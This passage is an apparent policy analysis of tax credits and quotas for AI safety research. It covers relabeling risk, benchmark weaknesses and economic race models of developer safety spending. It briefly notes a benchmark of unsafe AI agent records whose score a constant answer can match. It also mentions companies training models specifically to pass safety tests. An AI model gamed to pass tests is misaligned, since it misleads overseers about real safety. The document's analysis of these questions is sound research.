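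Recapture lets the government take back past credits based on evidence that didn't exist when the company filed its claim. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose it only after a serious safety failure. That rule would penalize unlucky companies as well as those that did bad research, and it would miss a company that mislabeled half its claim but had no accident. Recapture would work better if it applied to false records, with interest and a penalty, for as many years as the records exist.

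A narrow list, revised every year, stops companies from stretching broad headings such as "responsible development". It could start with subjects that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, such as small models trained to misbehave. In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss some capability research. This rule is sensible, and for a credit it means paying only for work that is clearly safety research. They also ignore work that uses little computing, but a credit can't, because it would pay for salaries too.

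A narrow list misses good ideas nobody has thought of yet, and every revision invites lobbying. The list also goes out of date. Corporate research on the safety of AI agents was scarce up to March 2025, despite a boom in applications, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). A subject like that can deserve a subsidy one year and be ordinary product development two years later, when customers demand it. But a company planning a three-year project would want a promise that its subject will stay on the list.

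Payment for results avoids the question of costs altogether. The government sets a target, such as a filter that withstands a certain attack, and pays whoever reaches it. Padding a budget then gains nothing. The weak point is the measure. One benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and judge whether they were unsafe. Its main score can be matched by a model that gives the same answer every time. If a share *π* of the records really are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" earns a score of

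2*π*/(1 + *π*)

With *π* at 52.7%, that comes to 0.69, which beat five of the 21 real models.

Better scoring would fix that case, but scores would still be a poor guide to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks that researchers already knew about and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. They suggest weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request. In the data they use, 0.05% of requests to chatbots concern self-harm and 0.79% concern violence or extremism. Refusing one more in every hundred such requests would therefore prevent about 0.5 harmful answers about self-harm and 7.9 about violence or extremism per 100,000 requests of all kinds. A government that paid the same for each percentage point of improvement would pay about 16 times as much to prevent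 a harmful answer about self-harm as to prevent one about violence or extremism.

Many of the benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) did not know whether anyone used their tests as intended, or at all. Payment for results would give companies a strong reason to use these tests, and to train models specifically to pass them. It also pays nothing for careful work that fails, so it suits engineering problems with a clear goal better than basic research.

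A credit would probably work best if it combined certification of whole research programs, records of computing use and time spent that are kept as the work happens, and a narrow list of eligible research that excludes doubtful cases. Officials could pay separately for results on the few problems where results can be measured well.

### Whether relabeling would be irrational

A little arithmetic helps to test Arbel's claim that companies would be irrational to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research. Relabeling a dollar of work that the company would have done anyway is worth

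*c*[1 − *p*(1 + *f*)]

where *c* is the credit rate, *p* the chance that inspectors catch it, and *f* the penalty as a share of the credit. The usual American penalty for an overstated claim is 20%. With a 25% credit and a 50% chance of detection, each relabeled dollar still earns an expected 10 cents. Cheating stops paying only when inspectors catch it more than 83% of the time.

A developer that relabeled $192 million of spending as safety research, the amount that would match the average Chinese company's share, could therefore expect to gain about $19 million. Arbel's point about reputation applies here, because a company that valued its name would not falsely claim safety research for that amount. If the public found out and OpenAI lost even 0.15% of its 2025 revenue, the loss would cancel the gain.

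But in doubtful cases, companies choose the more profitable of two honest descriptions, as a tax department would by filing RAG-Reward under alignment. If inspectors disagree, the company repays the credit, probably without a penalty, and few journalists would call it a scandal. Without a penalty, and leaving aside the cost of the paperwork, a company gains on average from relabeling unless detection is certain. Arbel's claim is plausible for fraud but wrong for doubtful cases, where most of the money would be.

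Arbel concedes that companies could in principle game a tax credit and suggests adding prestige, such as a public leaderboard for safety, which is harder to fake. But given the correlations that Ren and colleagues found, a company could top a leaderboard built from the wrong benchmarks without faking anything, simply by having the most capable model.

### Fixed shares for safety need the same definition

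Several proposals would require companies to spend a set share of their resources on safety, instead of paying them to do it:

- In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.
- AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require some percentage of computing for safety research, preferably with the results open to others.
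- ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies to commit a quarter of their computing once models reach a certain score on an index of AI capability.

None of these policies works without a rule for what counts as safety research, and a quota would give developers much more reason to relabel capability work than a credit would. Under a one-third quota, a developer that spends $10 billion on research, including $600 million on safety, would have to move about $2.7 billion from capability work to safety. Relabeling a dollar of capability research earns the developer 25 cents under a 25% credit, but under the quota it would let the developer keep a full dollar of capability research that the law meant to end.

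## Whether cheaper safety work makes competing developers safer

Even if officials could perfectly distinguish safety research from capability research and gave credits only for safety research, AI systems might end up no safer. A developer that gets a good safety method cheaply may cut its own safety budget or use the method to release a more powerful model sooner. Economists have mostly studied these reactions with mathematical models because nobody has good data on them from AI companies.

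### The safety tax

The safety tax is the performance that a developer gives up by being safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens to safety when computing gets cheaper.

Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning a prize, such as leadership of the market. More safety lowers the chance of a disaster, in which nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. Higher performance can also make a system harder to keep safe. In symbols, a developer's performance *p* and safety *s* are

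*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the computing it uses for performance and for safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, *α* and *β* how quickly extra computing pays off, and *θ* how much performance gets in the way of safety. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90% chance. If *θ* is 1, doubling performance halves the odds.

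With the prize counted as 1, each developer tries to maximize

*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ)

where *σ* is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, *q* the developer's chance of winning, *d* its loss in a disaster and *r* the price of computing. Jensen and colleagues could not solve this with a formula, so they had a computer find the outcome for many combinations of values. Their findings are patterns in those results, which they did not prove in general.

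When developers are identical and all computing gets cheaper, safety improves only if *θ*, which measures how much performance makes safety harder, is less than *α*/*β*. Doubling computing for both safety and performance multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(*α* − *θβ*), so it makes a developer less safe when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

But Jensen and colleagues studied cheaper computing for any use, whereas a safety credit would lower the price of safety work only. The model can represent this if computing for safety has its own price. Suppose two developers compete for a $10 billion prize, and each would lose $5 billion in a disaster and starts with a 90% chance of avoiding one. Let *α* and *β* be 0.5 and *θ* be 1.5. The table values computing at its pre-subsidy price.

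| | Safety computing per developer | Performance computing per developer | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $405 million | $405 million | 19.0% |
| All computing at half price | $848 million | $725 million | 20.1% |
| Only safety computing at half price | $729 million | $494 million | 16.8% |

When all computing is half price, each developer does more than twice as much safety work, but the risk still rises. When only safety computing is half price, the risk falls, although developers also spend 22% more on performance because a prize is worth more to a developer that is more likely to survive to collect it. If performance had stayed the same, the risk would have fallen to 14.7%, so faster development cancels about half of the reduction in risk. The numbers are invented, but for two identical developers the results go in the same direction whenever *θ* is positive and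 *α* is at most 0.5.

This is another reason to worry about relabeling. A developer that claims the credit for capability work also gets cheaper computing for performance, which brings it closer to the case in which the risk went up. A credit for all AI research, like South Korea's, has this effect without any relabeling. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that giving each company more resources always speeds up the arrival of human-level AI, and raises or lowers the risk depending on how many companies are racing.

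### Subsidizing one developer

A credit without a cash refund would be worth much more to a profitable developer than to one with years of past losses still to deduct, so it would favor some competitors over others. Jensen and colleagues tested subsidies of this kind, again applied to all computing.

A large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. This amounts to paying for a monopoly, and it works only if the developer wants more performance solely to win the race. A smaller subsidy can make everyone less safe, because rivals that fall behind neglect safety to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, though companies may behave differently.

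If a modest subsidy must go to one of two developers, the better choice depends on *θ*. Suppose one developer (the leader) is more productive than the other (the laggard), and either could cause a disaster. When *θ* is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and it is safer to help the laggard because helping the leader pushes the laggard to take risks. When *θ* is high, both are reluctant to invest in safety, and it is safer to help the leader because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on it. At the highest values of *θ* in the example, no subsidy was safest. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better than helping the laggard whenever performance makes safety harder.

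Subsidizing the more safety-minded developer reliably improves safety only in extreme cases, such as when that developer thinks safety is hard to achieve, its rival thinks it is trivially easy, and only the winner can cause a disaster. When their views are closer, the subsidy can do harm. If "safety-minded" instead means that a developer expects to lose more in a disaster, it can be safer to subsidize its less worried rival, because the more worried developer won't cut many corners even when it is behind, while the rival will.

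A government would struggle to apply any of this because it would have to know *θ* and what each company believes. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the study, concludes that price changes alone are not especially promising and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit are "probably much better".

### When one company's safety work replaces another's

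Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models an AI provider and the businesses that bear the losses when its product fails, such as competing travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers. Both sides can pay for extra safety training. The provider invests because it can charge more for a safer model.

A business stops investing when another unit of safety would cost more than the accidents it prevents. It counts the provider's work toward that total and makes up only the difference:

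*k*\* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^*ρ*)

Here *k*\* is what the business invests, *k*ₘ is the total investment it wants, and *n* is what the provider invests. The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general safety training carries over to the business's own tasks, so *n*^*ρ* is the provider's useful contribution.

Suppose each business wants a total of 100. If the provider contributes 40, a business adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 70, the business adds only 30, and the total is still 100. With *ρ* at 0.5, the provider had to roughly triple its investment, from 1,600 to 4,900, and its customers' chatbots are as safe as before. The money isn't wasted, because the provider does once what every business would have done separately, much as Sematech tested machines for all its members. The public gets the same level of safety at a lower cost. The total rises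 only if the provider contributes more than 100, at which point the businesses invest nothing.

So the government should subsidize whichever side determines the total. The table shows the total under a 25% subsidy, assuming that *ρ* is 0.5 and that doubling safety investment halves the cost of accidents.

| Before the subsidy | Subsidy to the businesses | Subsidy to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Provider 40, each business 60 | 115 (provider 30, business 85) | 100 (provider 53, business 47) |
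| Provider 130, businesses nothing | 130 | 143 |

In the first case, subsidizing the businesses leads the provider to cut its own work from 40 to 30, because customers will pay less for safety training that they can now do cheaply themselves. Part of the public money therefore replaces the provider's own spending. The subsidy still raises the total amount of safety work, whereas the same subsidy to the provider does not.

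Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that businesses are all alike and regulators enforce every rule perfectly. It therefore can't predict how much safety work Anthropic would drop if Google published a good method or the Alignment Project paid for one. But a frontier developer that does safety research mainly to satisfy customers would have the same reason as the businesses in the model to stop that research once its product was safe enough for those customers.

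### Using safer methods to go faster

A developer can also respond to better safety methods by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. In a classic 1975 study, Sam Peltzman found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how this could happen with a single AI developer and no race.

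Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where *C* is how capable a model the developer releases and *S* is the amount of safety research that others have done. The developer values survival without the model at 1 and each unit of capability at 1 more, so it maximizes e^(−*C*/*S*) × (1 + *C*) by choosing *C* = *S* − 1. With 2 units of safety research, it releases a model with a capability of 1 and has a 61% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Doubling the safety research to 4 units leads it to choose a capability of 3, which lowers that chance to 47%.

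The result depends on useful capability having no limit. If the developer can't go beyond a capability of 3, then 8 units of research raise the chance to 69%. According to the post, airplanes followed a similar path. The first ones were so dangerous that hardly anyone flew, and accidents grew more common as planes became safe enough to use. Further improvements then made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from a reckless pilot. In car racing, where a slightly higher speed can win, drivers seem to offset safety improvements much more.

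AI developers have a lot to gain from more capability, but their chips limit how fast they can get it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* reports a surprising result from a related model. Better safety methods help most when developers care little about safety, because such developers are already advancing as fast as they can. More careful developers have room to speed up, so a small improvement in safety methods may bring no benefit, and only a very large one is sure to help.

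A developer acting rationally in its own interest can still release a model too early. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion and be worth another $20 billion to customers. A disaster would cost $500 billion, of which the developer could pay only $50 billion. The developer will release the model once the chance of disaster is below 20%, but the public benefits only if it is below 6%. Research that cuts the risk from 25% to 10% therefore leads to a release with $30 billion of benefits and an expected disaster cost of $50 billion. If the research cut the risk to 2% instead, the release would be a clear gain for society.

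Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the benefit of more productive safety research would be canceled by faster development. In one scenario, three developers race toward AI that outperforms human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers kept the same pace, the chance would fall to 63%. But with less danger left to remove, they gain less by waiting. They raise the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the cases with more productive safety research, faster development cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, so most of the benefit remains. These figures depend on assumed risks.

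A credit's effect would also depend on where the extra safety computing came from. In a companion paper on a single developer, Gan shows that taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them. Arbel wants a credit to draw computing from capability research, but a company could collect the same credit by serving fewer customers and developing new models just as fast.

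Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give a reason for more optimism. Two companies improve their AI while the level of capability that is safe rises steadily, and the danger begins once the leader goes past it. Companies that stay at the safe level still improve as fast as safety research allows, so faster safety research makes restraint less costly. If the yearly chance of disaster beyond the safe level is constant, both companies do better by staying there together than by racing together when that chance is above

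(1 − *g*) × *m*

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the companies' top speed and *m* is how fast their profits would grow if both raced. With *m* at 10% a year, the chance of disaster has to exceed 5% a year when safety moves at half speed, but only 2% when it moves at 80%.

No matter how fast safety research goes, racing can still be each company's best response if it expects the other to race. Restraint also requires the companies to see each other's progress, so hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain. In Gan's model, developers choose one pace and stick to it, while in Fudenberg and Koh's they can pause and respond to each other. This difference partly explains why the two papers disagree about how better safety research affects the speed of development.

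### Safety methods and later rules

Most of these reactions depend on developers being free to choose their own level of safety. If a rule sets a minimum, a developer can't use a better method to go below it, and the method makes the rule cheaper to follow. In Tsoy's model, suppose regulators require a total of 130 from businesses that would have chosen 100. With a provider contribution of 40, each business has to add 90. If a subsidy raises the contribution to 70, each adds only 60. The subsidy, which would have bought no extra safety without the rule, now cuts each business's bill by a third. Since strict rules can slow the adoption of AI, a cheaper method lets regulators require more safety.

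Cars are another example. The United States began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the design it shared with other carmakers. Modeling Cooperation judges that people usually offset only part of the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets by taking more risks, a smaller offset than Peltzman estimated.

Some developers would adopt cheaper methods even if no rule required them. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and choose the measures that give the most safety for the usefulness lost. A cheaper measure gives such a developer more safety for the same sacrifice. The post warns that developers don't always choose this way.

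Rules about safety effort alone would not stop the race. In Gan's model, when every developer must raise its safety share of computing from 5% to 25%, developers take computing from customers and race faster, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and outside audits but does not limit their speed.

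Guest and colleagues consider alignment work "extremely valuable" despite the dangerous valley, and recommend licensing, which would let a regulator block a release that was riskier than the public would accept. A tax credit alone can't block a release, but the government could pay it only to developers that pass an independent audit, as the summary of Jensen and colleagues' study suggests, and raise the standard as models become more capable. A developer that used a subsidized method to take on more risk would then lose the credit, though it could still decide that being first was worth more.
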